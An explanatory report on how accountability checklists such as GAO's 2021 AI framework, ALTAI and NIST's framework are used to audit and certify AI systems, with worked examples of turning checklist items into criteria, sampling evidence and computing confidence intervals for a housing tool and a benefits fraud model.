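# How accountability checklists are used to audit and certify AI systems

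## What is an AI accountability checklist, and what is it used to audit?

An AI accountability checklist is a published list of practices, questions or requirements for judging how an organisation handles artificial intelligence. Governments, standards bodies, companies and university researchers have written such lists, which they usually call frameworks. Items can cover, for example, whether the developer recorded where the training data came from or whether staff can overrule the system's output. An assessor gathers evidence to answer each item and reports the gaps. The result may be an internal memo, a public audit report or a certificate, depending on who did the assessment and under what rules.

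AI audits can examine very different things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary maintained by two international standards bodies, gives management systems, processes, products and services as examples of what an auditor can audit. With AI, that could mean a hiring model, the team that built it or the company's risk committee, and a reader of the results cannot always tell which was audited. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) complains that "audit" has come to mean "many, many things" and warns that loose terms lead to "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". The stakes of this confusion are rising in the United States, where there are now state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for independent assessment (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026).

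### From principles to lists

Many of these lists grew out of statements of general values for AI, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that governments and expert groups published in the late 2010s. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued one of the best known in 2019, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) credits it with laying the groundwork for the EU's AI Act. Its guideline on accountability begins, "Mechanisms should be put in place to ensure responsibility and accountability". It is hard to fail an audit against that sentence because it doesn't specify which mechanisms are needed, who runs them or what record would prove that they exist. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds many later frameworks too abstract to put into practice.

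The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) shows how to turn a principle into audit criteria, using one of the UK's five AI principles, that systems should not discriminate unfairly. To audit a system for bias, an organisation has to establish what "bias" and "fairness" mean in the case at hand, what processes it has for fair development, which metrics it uses, and what result it would accept before deployment. Only the last of these produces a pass mark, and someone has to choose it. The guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", because an item without a pass mark is not yet a criterion, meaning a statement specific enough to check against evidence.

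Checklists also had a practical purpose. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, and an auditor who arrives after deployment cannot reconstruct records that nobody kept. Developers can at least use a checklist published in advance to learn which records an auditor will want.

### Four forms of checklist

The simplest checklist is a list of questions that an organisation answers about its own AI systems. In 2020 the same European expert group turned its seven requirements into such a list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. These questions can prompt a team to consider something it had overlooked, but they are a weak basis for an audit because the team judges itself and may be able to answer "yes" without any particular evidence. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework includes procedures for auditors as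 well as questions.

A control catalogue lists controls, which are measures that an organisation keeps in place to reduce a risk, such as a mandatory sign-off before release. One control can satisfy several laws at once, which makes these catalogues attractive. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) cross-references a small example, one person's AI Adoption Controls Framework, to the Act. Of 31 items drawn from the Act, Saxton counts 17 that a control meets directly, 13 that controls meet in part and one outside the catalogue's scope. These matches are Saxton's own judgement, drafted with AI assistance and reviewed a day later, so the count is a guide to the catalogue, not evidence that any company complies.

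Maturity scales replace yes-or-no answers with grades. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a scale with four grades: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. For the item on whether an AI system fits existing work, a team is Lagging if it has not considered how people do the task today, and Industry-Leading if it has approval for the way the system will fit into or change the business process. Grades give a weak organisation a next step to aim for, but assessors can disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins. The Intermediate description for this item starts with the same sentence as the Industry-Leading one, then adds that there is "some room for improvement", which two assessors could easily read differently.

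A requirement standard is a set of conditions that an organisation must meet. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has this form, and so do the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Certifiers need requirements because a certificate states that something meets them. Requirements are not necessarily precise, however, and in ISO/IEC's vocabulary they may be "detailed or general". A checklist can also combine forms. The Carnegie Mellon kit includes a maturity scale, interview questions, a chart of who is responsible for what, and a template for the final report.

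### One housing tool, five kinds of judgement

Suppose a European city buys a tool to rank applications for social housing. *Essential Services*, a page of European Commission guidance on the AI Act, gives nearly the same system as an example. The software in that example evaluates applicants for eligibility, urgency and priority based on their income, household size, age, employment status and location. The Commission classes it as high-risk because it directly affects access to housing. The city, its residents and the vendor might hear five terms that sound alike.

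| Term | Meaning | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Gathering evidence and judging it against criteria fixed in advance | The city's audit office compares a sample of rankings with the city's allocation rules and reports its findings, the gaps between the two |
| Assurance | A reasoned statement, by someone other than the responsible party, of how far others can rely on a claim | An outside firm tells the council how far it can trust the vendor's stated error rate |
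| Conformity assessment | Any procedure for showing that something meets the requirements of a law or standard | The vendor checks the tool against the AI Act before selling it |
| Certification | A third party's written attestation that a product, process or management system meets a stated standard | A certifier attests that the vendor's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body examines the certifier and never looks at the tool |

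ISO/IEC's vocabulary puts most of these activities in order. An assessor selects material, such as a sample of case files, and establishes the facts by testing, inspection or audit. A review of that evidence follows, then a decision on whether it shows that the requirements are met. Only after that decision does a certifier issue a certificate, which is a statement ISO/IEC calls an attestation. An audit is therefore one way to gather the evidence for a certificate. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC notes that the statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

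The legal meaning of "conformity assessment" is the one most likely to mislead the city's residents, who may imagine an inspector. Under the AI Act as enacted in 2024, the vendor of a tool like this one carries out the assessment itself by "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The procedure doesn't involve a notified body, the Act's term for an independent assessor designated by a member state. Instead, the vendor verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex. Specialists also make mistakes about this, as when Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies evaluate high-risk systems in government services through external audits. Among the uses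 that the Act itself lists as high-risk, Article 43 provides for notified bodies only in biometrics. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and amended Article 43, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

Accreditation for AI is new. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, took applications until September 2025 from certifiers seeking recognition for ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The roadmap also considered certifying individual assessors and the methods they use, but not AI products, which were outside its scope. A vendor can therefore hold or commission a certificate that has little to do with how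 the housing tool ranks people.

Authors define "audit" and "assurance" differently. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, which usually happens after deployment and tends to be punitive. They use "assurance" for a process that also covers development, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement, with audits as one component. They acknowledge that other researchers call this whole process an "audit". The UK government defines assurance more broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation, and counts bias audits, risk assessments and mathematical proofs among its techniques. This report uses "audit" in the broad sense given in the table, whether the auditor works inside or outside the organisation and whether the audit covers a company or a model. It uses "assurance" for the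 statement that someone other than the responsible party gives about a claim.

### Who assesses, and what they look at

ISO/IEC's scheme classifies assessors by their relation to the object they assess. A first party provides the object or is itself the object, so the vendor is a first party when it examines its own tool, as is a consultant it hires and controls. The city is a second party because it has a user's interest in the tool, and so is a consultant who works for the city. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool. The same office can change category depending on what it examines. The city's auditors are second-party assessors of the vendor's product, but they conduct an internal audit when they examine how the city's housing department uses the tool.

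Sources differ on who counts as a second or third party. ISO/IEC counts some regulators as second parties because it sees them as representing users, whereas *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists government separately. Kim and colleagues call an assessor "third-party" if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a company's internal audit department might qualify. For certification, the useful definition is the stricter one, in which a third-party assessor belongs to neither the audited organisation nor its customers.

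Audits also differ in what they examine. A process audit examines how an organisation builds and governs AI, including who approves a release, how the company handles complaints and whether anyone monitors errors. A system audit examines what the AI system does, for example by feeding the housing tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, similarly separates evaluations of AI systems from governance audits, and adds audits of training design, deployment and security. Kim and colleagues, following earlier work by the researcher Jakob Mökander, argue that an effective audit has to link process and system auditing, and note that there has been little dialogue between the researchers who study each.

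Process audits also distinguish between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness, terms that AI auditors share with financial auditors. For example, a city might require a caseworker to review every low-ranked application before it sends a refusal. Design effectiveness is whether this rule would work if staff followed it, which depends on whether the caseworker sees the full file, has time to read it and has authority to change the rank. Operating effectiveness is whether staff did follow the rule and it worked over a period. To test this, an auditor might pull forty refusals from the past six months and look for a record of the review in each. A policy document alone can support a judgment about the rule's design, but it can't show that staff followed the rule.

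### Documents, procedures and outcomes

The main problem with every kind of checklist is that an organisation can answer an item truthfully while its system still causes harm. How easily this happens depends on what the item is about.

Some items concern documents, such as whether the vendor has described the data it used to train the housing tool. The vendor may describe the data accurately and in full, and may even state that they contain few applicants with disabilities. This would satisfy the item, but the tool could still rank those applicants badly.

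Other items concern procedures, such as the caseworker's review. An auditor may find a signed record in all forty files. But even when staff follow the procedure, it protects almost nobody if the caseworker has two minutes for each file and confirms the tool's rank nearly every time.

Outcome items cover what the system produces or what happens to people, such as whether applicants in equal need wait equally long. They address harm more directly than other items do, but they can still miss it. A city that compares waiting times by ethnicity may miss a disadvantage for people with disabilities. If the tool's measure of need is skewed, equal treatment by that measure is weak evidence of fairness.

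Assessors using the Carnegie Mellon scale grade each topic twice, once for process and once for outcome. When they grade how well an AI system fits with existing work, a team could get the top process grade for securing everyone's approval but the bottom outcome grade because the old way of working was better. Kim and colleagues rely on the widely held premise that a good process helps produce a good outcome. They do not claim to have shown this, and say that testing it would take long studies across several fields.

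The researchers' own trial shows how hard outcome evidence can be to get. One of the two systems they applied the kit to was a tool that a public agency was testing to allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people who built, led or used the tool, but nobody in need of housing. One user wanted concrete information on the model's downstream effects and had no way to get it. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system. Although the method was written to cover both process and outcome, the trial relied on what staff said about the process.

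Documents and procedures are still useful. Auditors need records to trace a bad result back to a decision, and early in a project there may be nothing else to examine. Kim and colleagues argue that outside assessment may be most valuable at the very start, when an organisation is still deciding whether AI suits the problem, because mistakes are easier to fix then and the people who made the choices are still there. At that point the housing tool has not ranked anyone, so an auditor can establish that the vendor plans to measure errors and that the city has agreed on a limit, but cannot check the error rate until the system exists.

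## What does a framework written for auditors contain?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an accountability framework for auditors, third-party assessors and managers of AI programmes. It includes steps for gathering evidence on every item, which many other lists lack. Managers can use it to learn in advance what an auditor will want to see. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article for national audit offices around the world, presented the framework as a way for non-experts to "ask the right questions about AI systems".

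The framework has four principles, which together contain 31 practices: nine on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring.

| Principle | Level or purpose | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whole organisation | Clear goals; roles and responsibilities; values; workforce; stakeholder involvement; risk management |
| Governance | Individual system | Specifications; compliance; transparency |
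| Data | Developing the model | Sources; reliability; categorisation; variable selection; enhancement (the use of synthetic or filled-in data) |
| Data | Operating the system | Dependency between data streams; bias; security and privacy |
| Performance | Components, such as a single model | Documentation; metrics; assessment; outputs |
| Performance | Whole system | Documentation; metrics; assessment; bias; human supervision |
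| Monitoring | Continuous checks | Planning; drift; traceability |
| Monitoring | Continued or wider use | Ongoing assessment; scaling |

Each practice is a single sentence, such as "Assess reliability of data used to develop the models," followed by two to six questions and then three audit procedures. The practice on metrics appears twice with the same wording, once for components and once for whole systems.

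### How GAO made the list

GAO began work in February 2020. On 9 and 10 September 2020, its head, the Comptroller General, held a forum of 23 experts from 20 organisations, including federal and state auditors, technology companies, universities and a civil liberties group. GAO staff also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. GAO included a practice if two or more sources independently called it important for organisations that use AI. It drew the questions from the forum, interviews and documents. It based the procedures on the types of evidence in the Government Auditing Standards (the "Yellow Book"), the rules for audits of US public programmes.

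The two-source rule is evidence that informed people consider a practice important, but not that the practice prevents errors or harm. GAO's account of its methods includes no trial on a working AI system. The "independent validation" GAO reports was also less independent than the term suggests, because the people who commented on the draft were the forum's own participants and GAO's in-house specialists.

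### Three practices in full

The governance practice on roles and responsibilities calls on an organisation to define who does what, and with what authority, so that the system runs well, staff correct problems in time and oversight continues. It has two questions. What are the roles, responsibilities and delegated powers of the people who design, develop, deploy, assess and monitor the system? How far has the organisation made these clear to the people concerned? GAO gives the auditor three procedures:

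- Collect organisation charts, the charters of governance boards, and any policies or guidance that set out roles and authority.
- Review these documents to see whether they define the roles clearly, and whether the structure allows timely corrections and oversight.
- Interview managers and other stakeholders to find out whether people at every level understand who is responsible.

In the city with the housing tool, a charter might give the head of housing the power to suspend the rankings, and auditors might learn from interviews that no caseworker knows this. These steps mostly examine design effectiveness. The procedures for this practice do not mention minutes of meetings, but a forum participant suggested that auditors also collect them to check that the responsible people meet and carry out their roles.

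The data practice on reliability has four questions. Are the data behind the model accurate, complete and valid? Do they represent the populations that the system serves? How does the organisation make sure that it collects adequate and relevant data, but no more than it needs? What has it done to correct weaknesses? The procedures are:

- Collect the organisation's own assessments of data reliability, records of where the data came from, records of corrections, and samples of the training data.
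- Review the samples for accuracy, completeness, validity and representativeness, run a statistical analysis on them to verify the organisation's assessment, and judge whether the corrections were appropriate.
- Interview the people who manage the data, along with IT, legal and policy staff, social scientists and civil liberties advocates.

Here the auditor does some original work, which in the housing case could mean comparing the share of disabled applicants in the training sample with their share of the city's waiting list. The data must measure the right thing as well as be complete and accurate. GAO recounts a study of a US health-care model that used patients' past medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients tended to cost less than white patients with the same needs, so the model gave them risk scores that were too low, a problem that correct and complete billing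 records would not have fixed.

The performance practice on assessing components requires an organisation to measure each component against defined metrics, to ensure that it works as intended and fits the programme's goals. Its three questions are about how the organisation documented and assessed its choice of mathematical techniques, whether that choice was appropriate, and whether the training process suited each component. The procedures go further:

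- Collect documentation on training, data quality, internal controls and edge case testing, which uses inputs at the extremes of the expected range. Also collect the models, the software code and the operating parameters.
- Review the data quality assessments against the original test plans, and run test cases through the models to check whether results are reproducible and how accurate they are.
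- Interview data scientists, engineers, developers and programme managers about how the components perform and work together.

None of the three questions covers how well the component performs. A manager who used only the questions could explain the choice of algorithm at length without reporting an error rate, which the auditor would get by following the second procedure. This is a good reason not to treat the questions as the whole checklist.

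### How much testing the auditor does

Each practice has one "collect", one "review" and one "interview" procedure, which makes 93 if each counts once, however many instructions it contains. Only one of them, GAO's review procedure for assessing components, explicitly tells the auditor to test the AI by running the model or system. The other 92 rely on documents, data, recorded outputs or interviews.

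A looser rule would also count procedures in which the auditor examines the data or the model's outputs directly, instead of reading documents about them. This adds six: the review steps for data reliability, variable selection, enhancement, dependency, bias in the data, and component outputs. The total is still only seven of 93. The categorisation step is borderline because the auditor must judge whether data are valid, but the step lists only the data's structure and processes as material. All 31 interview procedures rely on what people tell the auditor.

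The one test applies only to components, so an auditor of the housing tool would run the ranking model. For the whole system, which includes the screen that caseworkers see and the rules that turn a rank into an offer, the auditor reviews the organisation's own testing. To check the system's results for bias between groups, the auditor reviews the organisation's performance records, but has no explicit instruction to measure bias independently.

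Experts at the forum were more open to direct testing. They said auditors could run input-output tests themselves, feed in large amounts of random data to see whether the system crashes, and check its performance across demographic groups. They also described serious obstacles. Vendors may withhold source code to protect their intellectual property. One participant said audits of code can take up to five years, and auditors may lack the expertise to read it. In testimony, GAO's chief data scientist presented the framework alongside GAO's work on the shortage of digital skills in the federal government (Ariga, 2023). GAO does not say that these obstacles determined its procedures, but they would make a list of compulsory tests hard to carry out.

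GAO advises agencies buying AI systems to write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts. It cites Canada's government, which keeps the right to test automated decision systems, including proprietary software, when an audit or investigation requires it. Without such a clause, an auditor may be unable to carry out even the one test in the list.

The Yellow Book recognises three types of evidence. Testimonial evidence comes from people, documentary evidence from existing records, and physical evidence from directly inspecting or observing people, property or events. The "interview" procedures produce testimony, most of the "collect" and "review" procedures deal with records, and almost none of the procedures involve observation. One question on human supervision, for example, is how far the organisation has followed its own procedures. The auditor collects those procedures,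 workload assessments and test plans, then interviews developers and users, but the steps don't include watching a caseworker at work or sampling decided cases. These steps alone test whether the organisation's procedures are well designed (design effectiveness) much better than whether staff follow them in practice (operating effectiveness). GAO handles this better under traceability, where the auditor reviews monitoring records to see whether staff followed the established processes.

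### A list without a pass mark

GAO states that the framework does not specify exact evaluation criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because these often depend on what the AI is for. Not every practice applies to every system, and the framework has no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy risks. Nearly half of its 108 questions begin "To what extent", but it gives no scale for answering them. INTOSAI Journal also credited the framework with establishing "a benchmark to assess safety, fairness, and effectiveness", which is too generous if a benchmark is a level to reach.

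The auditor therefore has to find criteria elsewhere. Forum participants suggested the organisation's own requirements and internal controls, laws and regulatory guidance, and established standards in related fields such as cybersecurity. Because the framework has no pass mark, the result depends heavily on which criteria the auditor chooses. The framework is still usable, and GAO has since used it in an audit of the Department of Homeland Security.

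Relying on the organisation's own requirements is the most awkward option. Under the practice on drift, the organisation decides how much change over time is acceptable in the data a system receives or in the way its outputs relate to its inputs. The auditor then judges whether that range suits the risks. An organisation that sets a generous range will rarely exceed it, and GAO provides no number for an auditor who objects to cite. A similar problem can arise with bias. According to forum participants, some organisations avoid collecting data on characteristics such as race and sex because they fear legal liability, so they have no results by group for an auditor to review.

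### Three other lists

GAO's framework falls between lists for people who build AI and technical guides for auditors. The European expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is for teams assessing their own systems. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome in the framework. *Auditing machine learning algorithms* is a white paper for public auditors, which the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK first issued in 2020.

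| List | Intended user | Form of item | Audit procedures and evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO framework | Managers, auditors and third-party assessors | A practice with questions | Three procedures for each practice, with the documents to collect and people to interview | None |
| ALTAI | Teams assessing their own AI | A question | None for an outside auditor | None |
| NIST framework and Playbook | Organisations that build or use AI | An outcome, with suggested actions | Questions to document, but no audit steps | None; each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk |
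| Audit offices' white paper | Public auditors | Risks and audit questions, arranged by stage of development | Suggested audit methods and documents | None |

The frameworks' items on bias show the difference. ALTAI has a team consider whether it has a strategy or procedures to avoid unfair bias. The matching outcome in NIST's framework is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. Under GAO's framework, an auditor obtains those results and reviews whether performance differs between populations. A team could answer "yes" on ALTAI with only a strategy document, but GAO's auditor would need results for each group.

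These lists also influenced one another. GAO cites the white paper in discussing four of its practices. One borrowed point concerns overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on new cases. If developers test a model on some of the records they trained it on, its results will look better than they should. GAO turned this into a question about how the organisation separates its training and test data, but the procedures for that practice do not include a check for records that appear in both. GAO told NIST about its framework in a short email, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), while NIST was preparing its own. NIST's Playbook now includes GAO's framework among its resources.

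The NIST entry in the table describes version 1.0. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes would affect which risks the framework names but would not add audit procedures or a pass mark.

### Generative models and agents

GAO finished its literature search in the summer of 2020 and mostly had in mind systems that classify things or predict numbers. Federal agencies now use AI much more widely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 reported uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Many of the practices apply equally well to generative models, which produce text, images or other content. An agency still needs clear goals, a responsible official and a plan for monitoring. The question on adversarial testing, in which testers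 try to make a system misbehave, is arguably more useful now than it was in 2021.

The framework fits less well where the auditor has to measure something. GAO's one test of the model uses statistics such as precision, the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, and recall, the share of deserving cases that the model flagged. Both require a correct answer for each case. If the housing tool wrote summaries of applicants' files, one file could have many acceptable summaries, and a fluent one might leave out an eviction notice. An auditor could write a scoring guide for omissions and false statements, but would get no help from the framework.

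Another difficulty is that the reliability procedures depend on samples of the model's training data, which an agency may be unable to obtain if it rents a commercial model. In *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Harris (2025), a GAO director, noted that developers often train generative systems on text and images from the internet, and that the source is not always clear. Harris nevertheless recommended the 2021 practices to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department's reported AI uses had risen from 40 to 229 in a year and included a generative tool in development for medical imaging. The governance practices may well help the department, but it's hard to see how an auditor could complete the practices on training data if the model's developer won't share that data.

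The framework also assumes a buyer with a good deal of control. When it came out, FedScoop reported that it made requirements, documentation and evaluation "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that officials should not leave to contractors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a choice between agency-directed and vendor-driven approaches to buying AI. An agency that buys a vendor's finished product may never have written the technical specifications that the auditor is supposed to collect. The vendor may also update the model without warning. The agency can detect a change by running the same test prompts every week, but it cannot compare incoming data with training data it has never seen.

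The 2021 list barely covers agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. For human supervision, GAO borrows three categories from Singapore's AI governance framework: a person makes the final decision, a person monitors and can step in, or the system acts with no option of human override. An agent handling a housing application might fall into all three within a few minutes. It could search records freely, draft a letter while a caseworker watches, and need approval to send it. An auditor would want a list of the accounts and tools the agent can use and a log of what it did with them. The 93 procedures mention neither, although an auditor could reasonably demand both as "operational documents". GAO's auditors already encounter such systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 review of the US Department of Defense, examined agentic AI among other uses.

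GAO does not appear to have revised the framework. The web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) listed no revision or supplement in June 2026, and GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) still relies on the 2021 version. NIST, by contrast, issued a document in July 2024 on risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, reports that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 makes AI oversight a priority and aims to hire specialists faster, but mentions no new edition.

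The GAO strategy sets new rules for the office's own use of generative AI. Staff must review AI-generated content before it informs their audit work, ground it in sources that others can verify, and disclose it. For commercial models, GAO plans to rely on contract terms, vendor assurances and security controls around the model. These rules address problems that the 2021 practices handle poorly, and an auditor could adapt them into criteria for other agencies, but GAO has not added them to the framework. GAO rates its own progress in this area as "foundational", the lowest of three levels. It also plans to extend the data reliability checks in its standard audit process to cover AI-generated information.

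## How does an auditor turn a checklist item into a test and a finding?

Before an organisation can fail an item such as "metrics are defined and performance is assessed", someone must decide what counts as failing. GAO's framework leaves that decision to the auditor. Suppose a benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year, about 10,000 of them fraudulent, and uses a model to flag suspicious ones. The agency withholds payment on a flagged claim until a caseworker reviews it, and may refuse the claim only after the caseworker has read the file and recorded a reason. This example is fictional, but the steps an auditor would take are ordinary.

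### Scope and choice of items

The auditor starts by writing down what the audit covers: version 4 of the model, the score above which it flags a claim, the caseworkers' review, and the past twelve months of claims. The version number matters because results for version 4 may not hold for version 5. An audit that left out the caseworkers would cover only the software, although claimants experience both together.

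The auditor next chooses which items to test. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the Yellow Book, directs auditors to "key controls". These are often controls whose failure could do serious damage before any other control detects it, controls that catch the failures of other controls, or both. The caseworkers' review meets both descriptions, so the auditor tests it. The auditor can drop GAO's practice on synthetic data if the developer used none, but should record the reason, because an agency that gets its weak items excluded will look better than it is.

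### From item to criterion

GAO's practice on metrics calls for measures that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible". Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, meets all three criteria but would be a poor choice here. Suppose the model flags 6,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 6,650 of the 190,000 honest ones. Its accuracy is 94.7%, which is lower than the 95% a program would score by never flagging a claim.

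The same results look very different under other metrics. The model wrongly flags only 3.5% of honest claims, but more than half of the claims it flags are honest. An auditor mainly concerned about delayed payments might choose the share of honest claims that the model flags as the metric, and add a separate criterion for the frauds it misses.

A metric also needs a threshold. GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book's page on evidence and findings, allows auditors to take criteria from a contract, and the agency's contract with the developer sets a limit of 4%. The auditor should still ask where that number came from, since it would allow the agency to delay payment to as many as 7,600 honest claimants a year. The finished criterion might read:

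> In a random sample of the past year's claims that investigators have checked in full, version 4 flags less than 4% of honest claims, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is also below 4%.

Under the final clause, a result counts against the agency if the sample is too small to be conclusive. The auditor and the agency should agree on how to treat such a result before the test, because afterwards each will know which wording favors it.

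Another auditor could reasonably have picked a different metric, sample or limit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warns that such differences in measures, test conditions and acceptance rules make audit results hard to compare. The field has not settled on common choices. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities.

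### What evidence is enough

The 2024 revision of the Yellow Book, *Government Auditing Standards*, applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It requires "sufficient, appropriate evidence". Evidence is sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness refers to the quality of the evidence, which GAO divides into relevance, validity and reliability. A large volume of evidence does not make up for a lack of any of these.

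The agency could easily supply a lot of poor evidence. Its records of 12,650 flagged claims are relevant to what happens after a flag, but they can't show how much fraud the model missed. If the agency closes a case as "fraud" whenever a claimant fails to answer a letter, some of those claimants will have moved house or given up, so the label is not a valid measure of fraud. To check reliability, the auditor could give the same files to two investigators and compare their verdicts.

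This is why the criterion calls for a random sample that investigators have checked in full, including claims the model did not flag. This is expensive because investigators would have to check every claim in a sample of about 2,100, of which roughly 2,000 would be honest.

GAO also gives rules of thumb for comparing evidence. Evidence that auditors observe or compute themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Testimony is more reliable from people who can speak freely and have no stake in the answer. When officials supply information, the auditor has to find out what they did to make sure it was reliable. If a manager says "we test the model every quarter," the auditor therefore has to follow up, and the test logs are better evidence than the manager's statement.

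When adequate evidence doesn't exist, the auditor can look for corroboration elsewhere, narrow the audit's objectives, or disclose the limitation and word the conclusion to reflect it. The lack of evidence can also be a finding. The auditor may not, however, base a finding on evidence already judged inadequate.

### Testing the model

The developer reports that, in its own test, the model wrongly flagged 40 of 2,000 honest claims (2%). The auditor first reruns that test with the same model version, data and settings. GAO advises organisations to document their test plans well enough for an outsider to reproduce the results, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* proposes that the audit state the tool, its version and the main settings. If the rerun also gives 40 wrong flags, the developer reported its test correctly. If it gives 55, something is missing from the record,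 perhaps a step that removed awkward cases.

A successful rerun leaves open whether the old test still describes the agency's claims. For that the auditor runs the model on the fresh sample, where it wrongly flags 70 of 2,000 honest claims. The error rate is 3.5%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.035 ± 1.96 × √(0.035 × 0.965/2,000),

or about 2.7% to 4.3%. The estimate is below the 4% limit but the upper end is not, so the agency does not meet the criterion. The auditor can't say that the true rate exceeds 4%, only that the agency has not shown it to be lower. If the observed rate stayed at 3.5%, it would take about 5,200 honest claims to bring the upper end down to 4%.

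The difference of 1.5 percentage points between the two tests has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Either the claims have changed since the developer's test or that test was too easy, and the auditor needs to find out which before writing about the cause.

### Testing the human review

Caseworkers refused 7,000 flagged claims during the year. The auditor wants to know whether they followed the rule each time, but can't read 7,000 files.

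Assume that caseworkers break the rule in a share p of refusals. The chance that a random sample of n refusals contains no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the failure rate were 5% or more, a clean result would turn up at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.05, the required sample size is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. If all 59 sampled refusals meet the requirement, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

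| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Public auditors use nearly the same numbers. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published by GAO and the federal inspectors general, gives a minimum of 58 cases for 95% confidence (strictly, 94.9%) in tests of compliance. Under the manual, tests of controls usually need only 90% confidence, which takes 45 cases, because auditors also learn about the controls from their other work. An auditor of AI systems who has little evidence beyond the sample should be wary of using the smaller sample size.

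The arithmetic assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from a complete list. If the agency's list omits refusals that the software issued automatically, the sample will miss the cases that nobody reviewed. The arithmetic also assumes that each case clearly passes or fails, so the auditor defines a failure in advance, for example as "no reason recorded by an authorised caseworker before the refusal". Under GAO's manual, a missing file counts as a failure unless other evidence can take its place. If offices work in very different ways, each may need its own sample, because a pooled sample could hide a bad office among good ones.

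Even if the sample is clean, the failure rate could be just under 5%, which would mean almost 350 refusals a year without a proper review. The sample is also likely to miss rare, severe failures. If the agency wrongly cut off seven people in danger of losing their homes, that would be one refusal in 1,000, and a sample of 59 would have a 94% chance of missing all seven. An auditor concerned about these cases should look for them directly, by searching appeals and complaints or picking the files with the highest stakes. This targeted search can uncover a serious failure, but the auditor can't use it to estimate how common failures are.

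The result also doesn't carry over to a changed system. If version 5 flags twice as many claims, caseworkers will have half the time for each. Last year's 59 files came from the old process, so the agency would need a new sample.

Good controls can also fail when the sample is small. A control that works 99% of the time has a 45% chance of producing at least one failure in 59 cases. An auditor who expects occasional failures can plan a larger sample that allows for them. At 90% confidence, GAO's manual allows one failure in 78 cases or two in 105. The auditor has to choose the larger sample before testing begins. Otherwise, an auditor who finds one failure in 59 cases could draw 34 more, because one failure in 93 also meets the 95% standard. Allowing this would raise the chance of passing a control that fails 5% of the time from 5% to 7.5%. The manual generally rules out enlarging a sample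 after a bad result unless the auditor planned for it.

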